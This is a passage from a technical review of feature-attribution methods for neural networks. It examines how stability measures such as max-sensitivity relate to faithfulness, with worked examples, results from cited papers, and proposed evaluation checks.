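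An attribution that stayed the same across one of these pairs would be wrong about at least one sentence. The pairs are worst cases, because Ju and colleagues searched for them, and a model that can use only a handful of words may change which words it uses more readily than an ordinary classifier. The model's confidence may also have changed a lot, since only the predicted class had to stay the same.

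### Equal outputs with different reasons

Requiring exactly equal outputs does not solve the problem. Suppose a bank lends the lower of two amounts, the amount $x_1$ that the applicant's income supports and the amount $x_2$ that the house supports, both in thousands of dollars. A small ReLU network can compute this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Two applicants, at (200, 201) and (201, 200), both get a loan of 200. A slight increase in income would raise the first applicant's loan but not the second's, and a slight increase in house value would raise the second's but not the first's. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second. Both gradients are correct, and a method that gave both applicants the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

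Larger changes give a different picture. The table shows how far each loan falls when one of the two amounts falls.

| Fall in one amount | Applicant | Loan falls by, if $x_1$ falls | Loan falls by, if $x_2$ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (200, 201) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (201, 200) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | (200, 201) | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | (201, 200) | 9 | 10 |

The model's output responds completely differently for the two applicants when the input changes by 0.5, but almost identically when it changes by 10. An attribution meant to describe changes of 10 should therefore barely differ between them. So whether a faithful attribution should change between two inputs depends on which changes it is meant to describe.

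The same is true of the two-feature function that Yeh and colleagues use to show how abruptly a gradient can jump. At (20, 11.9), the gradient gives the second feature no credit. This is accurate for small changes but misleading for large ones, since raising that feature to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Yeh and colleagues therefore call the gradient unfaithful there.

Integrated Gradients is harder to defend in the loan example. With a baseline of (0, 0), its scores jump from (200, 0) to (0, 200), as they did for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The scores are meant to account for the whole loan, yet each pair gives one amount a score of zero, even though neither applicant could have borrowed anything without both amounts.

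The last step of the argument can also fail, because an explanation can change even when the model's reasons hardly do. A method that reports only the top few features, such as LIME when it keeps a single feature, may replace one feature with another that is nearly tied. More generally, an attribution reduces a complicated calculation to one score per feature, so there will always be inputs where it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such counterexamples are too easy to find to be very useful, and would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

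### When an attribution is too sensitive to be faithful

There is still a limit to how much a faithful attribution can change. Yeh and colleagues derive one from infidelity, which compares the output changes that an attribution predicts with the real ones:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation that the user chooses, such as removing 10 from one of the two amounts, and $I \cdot \Phi(x)$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The limit depends on two quantities:

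- $A$ is the most that the predicted drop can change, averaged over $I$, when the input moves by up to $r$.
- $B(x)$ is the most that the model's output can change when the input moves by up to $r$, and $B(x - I)$ is the same for the perturbed input, averaged over $I$.

If $A$ is larger than $B(x) + B(x - I)$, then

$$\max_{\|u\| \le r} \mathrm{INFD}(x + u) \;\ge\; \left(\frac{A - B(x) - B(x - I)}{2}\right)^2$$

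Moving the input changes the real drop, $f(x) - f(x - I)$, by at most $B(x) + B(x - I)$ on average. If the predicted drop changes by more than that, the average errors at the two inputs must add up to at least the excess. One of them is therefore at least half the excess, and squaring that half gives the bound.

The applicants in the loan example differ by 1 in each amount, so let $r = 1$, and let $I$ remove 10 from one amount chosen at random. The gradient's predicted drop changes by 10, while $B(x)$ and $B(x - I)$ are both 1. The bound is therefore $(8/2)^2 = 16$, and the gradient's infidelity is 40.5 for both applicants. If $I$ removes 0.5 instead, then $A$ is 0.5 and the bound does not apply. The gradient's infidelity is then 0 for both applicants, even though the gradient jumps just as far.

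The theorem does not identify which of the two inputs has the bad attribution, and it does not guarantee that attributions that change little are faithful. Yeh and colleagues suggest approximating $A$ by max-sensitivity, but their proof shows only that $A$ is at most max-sensitivity times the average length of $I$, and $A$ can be far smaller. Suppose the only perturbation of interest removes both of the first applicant's amounts, so that $I = (200, 201)$. The gradient predicts a drop of 200 before it jumps and 201 after, so $A$ is 1, although the gradient itself has changed by 1.41. A high max-sensitivity score therefore does not prove that an attribution is unfaithful. Proving that requires choosing perturbations and measuring how much the model itself changes.

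### What the explanation is for

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly constant for nearby inputs, and that someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs only if it still holds there.

Both reasons work when the model is close to linear near the input. At the kink in the running example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a slope of 1 predicts the output perfectly to the left of $x = 1$ and badly to the right. Reporting a slope of ½ on both sides would be stable but incorrect, since the true slopes are 1 and 0. Near the kink, the user needs to know how far each explanation can be trusted.

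Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which affects the classifier differently from image to image. They think the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels if the aim is to debug the model by tracing its output back to its inputs. If the aim is to understand the phenomenon that the model has learned about, the explanation should include only the features that the model uses consistently, and may need to be more stable than the model itself.

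Hancox-Li (2020) reaches a similar view from philosophy in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*. The paper argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world, and that how much this matters depends on the problem. A doctor who wants to learn which signs indicate a disease has good reason to ask for stable explanations, while an engineer who wants to know why the model flagged one particular scan has much less reason. The doctor's reason is separate from faithfulness to the model, because an attribution that is more stable than the model leaves out something the model used.

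People affected by a decision often also want recourse, which means knowing what they could change to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, require the attribution to point in a direction of change that would help the user enough, whenever such a change is within the user's reach. They prove that for any reasonable measure of what helps, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both meet this requirement and be continuous.

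One of their examples shows why. A website accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Its model computes $c^2$, where $c$ is the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the site requires $c^2 \ge 0.16$, and the user can change $c$ by at most 0.4.

At $c = 0.1$, only making the person lighter relative to the background can succeed, because reaching −0.4 would take a change of 0.5. At $c = -0.1$, only making the person darker can succeed. The two photos are almost identical and the model's output is 0.01 for both, but the changes that succeed are in opposite directions. A score that varied continuously between them would have to pass through zero, where it would give no direction, even though a successful change exists at every point in between.

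The theorem still allows stable recourse for some models, such as linear ones, where the same direction helps everyone. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving the user several attributions instead of one, so that someone at $c = 0$ would see both options.

### Standards relative to the model

The relative stability measures already allow for changes in the model's hidden layers or class scores. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, look instead at how steep the model is. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that two nearby inputs get similar attributions:

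$$P\big[\,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\| \le \lambda \|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\,\big]$$

The corresponding property of the model is probabilistic Lipschitzness, which holds with constant $L$ if, for at least a proportion $1 - \alpha$ of pairs of nearby inputs, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values then have an astuteness of at least $1 - \beta$ for $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$, where $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$. This $\lambda$ is the same as the constant in Lin and colleagues' limit, but the model no longer has to be smooth everywhere.

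The proof requires the model's outputs for the two inputs to stay close when the same features are missing from both, for every set of missing features. The four-step argument lacks this condition. Close outputs on the complete inputs are not enough, because a Shapley value also depends on the outputs for incomplete ones.

It also makes the guarantee hard to use. Khan and colleagues say that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when inputs with missing features are rare in the data. That seems backwards, because smoothness on the data is then almost no evidence of smoothness on the masked inputs. A model could be flat on all real data and very steep wherever a feature is set to zero.

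Their experiments support the general idea. They trained the same network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With the strong limit, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ for all three explainers they tested, including SHAP. When they checked the bound, however, they set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby, and the check covered broadly similar inputs more than slightly changed ones.

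They also compared LIME with SHAP on four tabular datasets, averaging astuteness over a range of $\lambda$. When the model was a neural network, LIME had higher astuteness on all four, with 0.506 against SHAP's 0.130 on a home-equity loan dataset. When the model was a logistic regression, SHAP had higher astuteness on three of the four, with 0.177 against LIME's 0.045 on the same loan data. Astuteness is computed from raw attribution scores, which favors methods that produce smaller scores, but the reversal is another sign that an explainer's stability depends on the model it explains.

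*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan) tests whether the attribution and the prediction respond to the same parts of an image. It applies random masks, usually 5,000 per image, that each remove a set of superpixels, and records how much each mask changes the model's confidence and the attribution. It then scores every superpixel on both changes and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. An attribution that never changed would get about 0, so the test does not reward stability alone.

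On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT had the highest correlation, 0.351. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which had scored 0.609 on MNIST, fell to −0.012. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, DeepLIFT did poorly and Integrated Gradients was among the best. Tan left out LIME because it would have taken too long to run, so the test does not yet show whether changes in LIME's attributions follow the model's.

*Rethinking Robustness* makes the most direct case against the usual measures. It argues that they blame the attribution method for weaknesses of the model, since a poorly trained model may really treat two similar images differently. Its alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness, averages the change in the attribution over inputs that satisfy two conditions:

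$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(\tilde{x}) - F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

where $F_y$ is the model's raw score for the predicted class. To find such inputs, the paper trains a separate image generator for each photograph, using about 1,500 copies of it.

The paper compared well-trained and badly trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The usual sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently depending on how well the model was trained. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained model (83.9% accuracy) and fourth for the badly trained one (56.9%). The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset.

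That consistency is limited evidence because the formula compares raw attribution scores, so the order could reflect which methods produce larger scores. The condition on the output is also loose. The paper's sample images use $\delta = 5$, and if the other class scores stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148. As printed, the penalty used to train the generator disappears only once the score has fallen by at least $\delta$, which pushes the outputs apart.

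A much smaller $\delta$ would not solve the main problem. The two loan applicants have exactly the same output, so they would count as similar for any $\delta$, and the measure would penalize the gradient for differing between them, even though that difference correctly describes the model.

The paper also measured fidelity, using a correlation like the one in Sensitivity-n. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was among the less robust methods and had higher fidelity.

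## How an attribution can be smooth and still wrong

The linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has the gradient (3, 1) at every input. This gradient describes the model exactly, and its max-sensitivity is 0. A method that returns (3, 1) for every input of every model also has a max-sensitivity of 0, although it never uses the model. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant attribution always minimises max-sensitivity, so sensitivity can be only a partial measure of quality.

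The local Lipschitz estimate and the relative stability measures have the same flaw, since they are also 0 for this method. An attribution map that showed the same bright disc in the middle of every image would get a perfect 1 on Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's combined score, well above any real method they tested.

Making an attribution partly constant also lowers its measured sensitivity, even though the constant part adds no information about the model. Suppose a method's attribution has length 1 and changes by at most 1.2 within the radius. Adding a fixed map of length 3, at right angles to the attribution, leaves the largest change at 1.2 but increases the length to $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.16$, so Captum's measure falls from 1.2 to 0.38.

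Completeness does not rule out empty attributions either. Divide the change in output equally among all $d$ features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{d}$$

These scores always have the right sum. If a perturbation changes the output by 1, the attribution changes by only $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0026 for a colour image with 150,528 values. But the scores don't show which pixels mattered.

An edge detector is more misleading because its output looks like an explanation. It marks where brightness changes sharply, for example by taking the difference between neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation changes no pixel by more than 0.02, it changes no difference by more than 0.04. But the detector doesn't use the model, so it traces the outline of a dog whether the model recognises dogs or returns random numbers.

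### Weight-randomisation tests

The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, can expose such maps. It compares a model's attributions before and after random numbers replace its trained weights. One version randomises a single layer at a time. The other starts at the output and randomises successive layers until no trained weights remain.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, summarise the results for six gradient-based methods on an ImageNet classifier. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU, hardly changed when the test randomised the layers nearest the input. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients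 maps still looked like the input image, but their scores had changed according to the similarity measures.

One reason for the mixed result is that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of 0, whatever the network. Suppose that 80% of an image is black and that two networks give unrelated scores to the rest. The rank correlation between the absolute scores is still 0.98, because the black pixels rank lowest in both maps. If the signs are random as well, the correlation between the signed scores is 0.

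Yeh and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind when they randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the original and new maps was 0.18 with signed scores and 0.61 with absolute ones. A method can therefore pass or fail this test depending on whether the software discards the signs.

Guided backpropagation may also have failed less clearly than it first seemed. Sriram and Conati cite later work that found errors in the original test's implementation of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. They ran their own version of the test on 900 ImageNet photographs and five convolutional networks, randomising one layer at a time, and added DeepLIFT and LIME. All the methods passed, including guided backpropagation.

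That result is weak support for any of them because the test is easy to pass. A method passes if the average structural similarity between the original and new maps is 0.99 or less. For Inception-v3, the average covers 17 layers, so a method would pass if randomising one layer reduced the similarity to 0.8 and randomising the other 16 had no effect.

LIME got the highest possible score on ResNet-50, an average similarity of 0. Seed noise could explain part of this, since a method that returned pure noise would pass easily. Comparing two LIME runs on the unchanged network would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

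A correct attribution for a randomised network may still highlight the edges of an object, because many random filters respond to edges. The test shows that the attribution has barely changed, but not how much it should have changed.

*Playing the Network Backward* examines this gap between a network's calculation and the resulting map. It compares maps and also measures how differently the backward pass distributes its weight over routes through the network. After randomisation, this distribution differed from the original almost as much as the distributions of two fully random networks differ from each other, yet some maps kept visible structure. This is possible because many sets of routes can add up to the same score for a pixel. The paper still counts an unchanged map as a failure, because the map is what a user sees.

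On the vision transformer, one of the paper's new methods had the lowest max-sensitivity in the main comparison (0.166). After full randomisation, its maps had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. Some of the method's stability may therefore come from structure that does not depend on what the model learned.

### How smoothing lowers sensitivity

None of this makes stability and faithfulness opposites. An attribution can be unstable because it picks up local detail that is irrelevant to the question, and averaging can remove that detail. Yeh and colleagues define a smoothed version of any attribution $\Phi$:

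$$\Phi_k(x) = \int \Phi(z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The kernel $k$ gives the weight of each nearby input $z$. SmoothGrad is the case where $\Phi$ is the gradient and $k$ is a normal distribution around $x$. Their Theorem 4.1 limits the sensitivity of the smoothed version:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

If the kernel depends only on $z - x$, moving $x$ by $u$ moves every point in the average by $u$. The smoothed attribution therefore changes by the average of $\Phi(z + u) - \Phi(z)$. The length of this change is at most the average length of these differences, and each difference has length at most the max-sensitivity at $z$.

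In the running example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient's max-sensitivity at the kink, $x = 1$, is 1 for a radius of 0.1. Averaging the gradient evenly over inputs up to 0.2 away reduces this to 0.25, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.5.

But the limit is a local average, so smoothing can raise the sensitivity at a particular input. At $x = 1.15$, the gradient is 0 everywhere within the radius, so its max-sensitivity is 0. The smoothed gradient's max-sensitivity there is 0.25 because its window reaches across the kink.

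The theorem also applies to raw scores, whereas Yeh and colleagues scaled attributions to length 1 in their experiments. As with Integrated Gradients, averaging can shrink the attribution as well as the change in it, so the change relative to the attribution's length may not fall.

### Whether smoothing also lowers infidelity

Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which smoothing makes an attribution more faithful, as measured by infidelity. For a perturbation $I$, let $\Delta(z) = f(z) - f(z - I)$ be the real drop in output at input $z$. The attribution at $z$ predicts a drop of $I \cdot \Phi(z)$. Two constants matter:

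- $C_1$ is the average squared difference between $\Delta(z)$ and $\Delta(x)$, divided by the average squared error from using the attribution at $z$ to predict the drop at $x$. It is small when the model's response varies much less over the neighbourhood than the attribution errs.
- $C_2$ is the share of that squared error that remains after averaging the predictions. It is small when errors at different points have opposite signs and cancel.

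Both use the worst case over all inputs $x$. The theorem is then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The constant $C_2$ accounts for the averaging, and the denominator accounts for comparing each prediction with the drop at its own input $z$ rather than at $x$.

The paper's condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$ is too loose. The denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below ¼, and a squared error cannot have a negative upper bound. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average infidelity only if $C_2$ is also smaller than the denominator. For example, if $C_1 = 0.01$, $C_2$ must be below 0.8.

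To smooth each attribution, Yeh and colleagues averaged it over 200 random points whose features differed from the input's by up to 0.2. The table gives the results before and after smoothing, averaged over 50 images. The "slope" rows leave out the multiplication by $x - x'$, so Integrated Gradients in those rows is the average gradient along the path.

| Data | Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Smoothed | Infidelity | Smoothed |
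|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, slopes | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| MNIST | Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
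| | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Infidelity fell in every row, so moderate smoothing need not make an attribution less faithful. But the large improvements are all on MNIST. For Integrated Gradients, smoothing lowered infidelity by 45% in the MNIST slope test, 4% on ImageNet and less than 1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, smoothing nearly halved the sensitivity but left the attribution about as unfaithful as before.

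Yeh and colleagues also calculated the attribution with the least possible infidelity, which amounts to a least-squares fit of the output drops to the perturbations. On ImageNet, with perturbations that remove square patches, this attribution had an infidelity of 0.04, far below every method in the table, but a max-sensitivity of 1.33, higher than all of them. On MNIST, the same approach gave low infidelity (0.46) and sensitivity (0.24), so the relationship between the two depends on the data and model.

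#### What people could infer from the maps

The paper's user study tested whether lower infidelity helps people. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model used only the picture and another used only the caption. Sixteen people saw attributions for both models and tried to identify which half each model used.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
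| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Least infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

With two models and 16 people, each percentage comes from 32 answers. The first three results are therefore 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, which is no better than guessing. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity by almost a third, but people gave only one more correct answer.

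The last result is clearly better than chance, but the task favoured that attribution. Yeh and colleagues computed it using perturbations that removed either the left or the right half of the image, the same two halves people had to choose between. The study is good evidence that an attribution can help when it matches the question, but it does not show that smoother maps help.

### When smoothing starts to cost faithfulness

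Averaging a model's gradients over nearby inputs gives the gradient of a blurred copy of the model, whose output at each point is the average of the original's outputs nearby. SmoothGrad therefore describes exactly how the blurred copy of $f$ responds to small changes, and its explanation is faithful to $f$ only as far as the copy resembles $f$. In the running example, $f$ outputs 1 at $x = 1$. The copy outputs 0.925 there if the average covers inputs up to 0.3 from the kink, and 0.25 if it covers inputs up to 3 away.

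The next table applies this to the input $x = 1.1$. The attribution should predict the effect of lowering $x$ by 0.15, which is a 0.05 drop in the output. A score of ⅓ would predict this drop exactly. Max-sensitivity uses a radius of 0.15.

| Distance averaged over | Score | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
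| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.51 |

Sensitivity keeps falling as the window widens, but infidelity reaches its minimum at 0.3 and then rises. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST when they widened the window from 0.1 to 2.0. The best width also varies between inputs. At $x = 2$, the model is flat and the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small decrease in $x$. A window of 3 gives a score of 0.33 there, so its infidelity is as large as that of the unsmoothed gradient at 1.1.

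The right amount of smoothing also depends on the size of the changes the attribution should describe. In the loan example from the previous section, a wide average changes the first applicant's scores from (1, 0) to about (0.5, 0.5). This reduces infidelity from 40.5 to 20.5 for perturbations that remove 10 from one amount, but raises it from 0 to 0.06 for perturbations that remove 0.5.

Averaging cannot make the gradient fully faithful for the larger changes. The perfect scores are (1, 0.9), since the loan falls by 10 or by 9, and they sum to 1.9. But the scores in every gradient of this model sum to 1, so the scores in any average of these gradients do too.

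Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad has a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. They also show that smoothing with a kernel makes explanations of a non-robust model more robust, and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network. The trade-off is compatible with Theorem 4.2, which guarantees lower infidelity only under certain conditions. Tan and Tian claim only that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust.

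They say they are the first to introduce this trade-off, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* identified a similar one between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) suggests why the trade-off arises in practice. ReLU networks rely on fine, high-frequency detail in images, and SmoothGrad removes that detail from the explanation while the model still uses it.

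Tan and Tian's other main result is that a robust model automatically gives robust explanations. That seems a better way to get stability, since the explanation stays faithful to the model in use. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered infidelity on MNIST, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.21 on the adversarially trained network and 1.78 on an ordinary one. But infidelity is measured in squared units of output, so if a model's outputs respond a third as strongly to every perturbation, infidelity falls to a ninth even if the attribution is no better in relative terms.

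Stabilising an attribution can also appear to help on one measure but not on another. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a stabilising step called MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on standard measures but greatly raised it on the paper's own robust versions of those measures. The paper suggests that the original attributions may have overfitted to artefacts. That is possible, but if the model responds to those artefacts, an attribution that omits them is less faithful to the model.

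### Whether stable methods are also faithful

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, because different robust methods should agree on some common themes. The constant attribution shows that robustness alone cannot guarantee faithfulness, but real methods might still tend to be both robust and faithful.

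Results from *Playing the Network Backward* give this view some support. On the vision transformer, SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity was less than half that of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad also did better on pixel flipping, a test that changes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the model's output falls. It scored 7.02, and the gradient scored 8.08. Lower values are better on both measures.

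Across the 11 configurations in the paper's main comparison, the rank correlation between stability and faithfulness is 0.34 for pixel flipping but 0.75 for selectivity, a similar test applied to the same maps. Four of the 11 are variants of the same new method, so neither figure is very reliable, but the strength of the correlation depends on which test is used. SmoothGrad's low fidelity in *Rethinking Robustness*, despite its stability, is evidence against a close link.

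#### A network with known answers

A stronger test needs a model whose important features researchers already know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that training a network on artificial data is not enough. Their trained network classified every training image correctly while ignoring the central objects it was supposed to use. They therefore set the weights of a second network by hand. It counts the pixels of several known colours and predicts the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally and the background does not matter.

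Each score measured how well an attribution matched the relevant pixels, combining precision (how much of the attribution falls on those pixels) with recall (how much of the relevant area the attribution covers). A method needed a score of 0.5 out of 1 to pass.

- Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0).
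- LIME passed or failed depending on how the software drew the superpixels. One algorithm fell below 0.5, another passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6, and a third passed at both levels.
- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It failed when Zhang and colleagues scored positive and negative contributions separately.

They did not measure input sensitivity, but measuring it can easily miss errors like these. A black baseline can give credit to background pixels in the same way for every image, and an attribution that repeats the same mistake is stable. Checking completeness does not reveal the mistake either.

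#### DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on text

If low sensitivity indicated faithfulness, DeepLIFT should resemble Integrated Gradients more than GradientSHAP. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found otherwise. They explained a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets and two measures:

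- Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes after removing the highest-scoring words. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is how much the output changes after removing everything except those words. Lower is better.

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worse than Integrated Gradients on both measures in all four datasets. However, the setup favoured Integrated Gradients, because Aghababaei and colleagues chose its baseline and number of steps using the same datasets, but ran the reference implementations of the other two. GradientSHAP took a tenth as long as Integrated Gradients, so it probably averaged far fewer gradients. The researchers also did not measure stability on this model, so the results cannot show whether the less faithful methods were more sensitive.

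### Checks to report beside a sensitivity score

A useful first check is to run a few dummy explanations through the same tests as the real methods. The table shows the expected results for four of them. The last one divides the change in output among the features in fixed random proportions, generated with the model's weights as the seed.

| Dummy explanation | Low input sensitivity | Changes with the weights | Complete | Beats random order when removing features |
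|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same map for every input and model | yes | no | no | if important features are often in the same place |
| New random map on every run | no | yes | no | no |
| Edge detector | yes, for small noise | no | no | if important features have edges |
| Output change in seeded proportions | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last dummy passes three tests without identifying any important features. An evaluation should therefore pair a sensitivity score with at least one check that changes the input and compares the model's response with the attribution. A real method should also clearly outperform the dummies. If a bright disc in the centre does nearly as well as Integrated Gradients on a set of photographs, the test mostly measures whether an attribution highlights the area where photographers tend to put their subjects.

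Removal tests such as pixel flipping, comprehensiveness and sensitivity-n are the easiest checks of this kind to run. Their main weakness is that removing features creates inputs unlike any in the training data. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues gave their hand-built network extra units that disturb its output whenever an unfamiliar colour appears. They then compared each test's ranking of the attribution methods with the ranking from the known answers.

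| Test | Rank correlation, normal network | With disturbance from unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adding the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removing them first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the disturbance, insertion was no better than a random ranking. Sensitivity-n held up best, but the test used one artificial network, and trained networks may react differently. Removing features in more than one way, such as blurring as well as blacking out, would show whether a ranking depends on the replacement.

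Infidelity has a similar problem because it depends on perturbations the user chooses. Smoothing can lower infidelity at one perturbation size and raise it at another, so a study should report it for at least two sizes, including one close to the radius of the sensitivity test. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output would make models with different output scales easier to compare.

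Checking completeness takes little compute and catches numerical errors, but the results can disagree with removal tests. When Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines for Integrated Gradients, the one that replaced words with the model's mask token had the smallest completeness error but the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Increasing the number of steps beyond 50 reduced the completeness error but barely changed the removal results.

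A weight-randomisation test should use signed scores and the same random draws for the original and randomised networks, with a repeat run on the original network as a control. The test can reject an attribution that ignores the weights, but passing shows only that the attribution depends on them in some way.

Tests with known answers avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but they use much simpler models than the ones people need to explain. Zhang and colleagues use their tests only to find failures, because a method that works on a colour-counting network may still fail on a trained one. Their results for Integrated Gradients and LIME also show that passing a test only validates the configuration tested, so the faithfulness checks should use the same baseline, superpixels and sampling budget as the sensitivity test.
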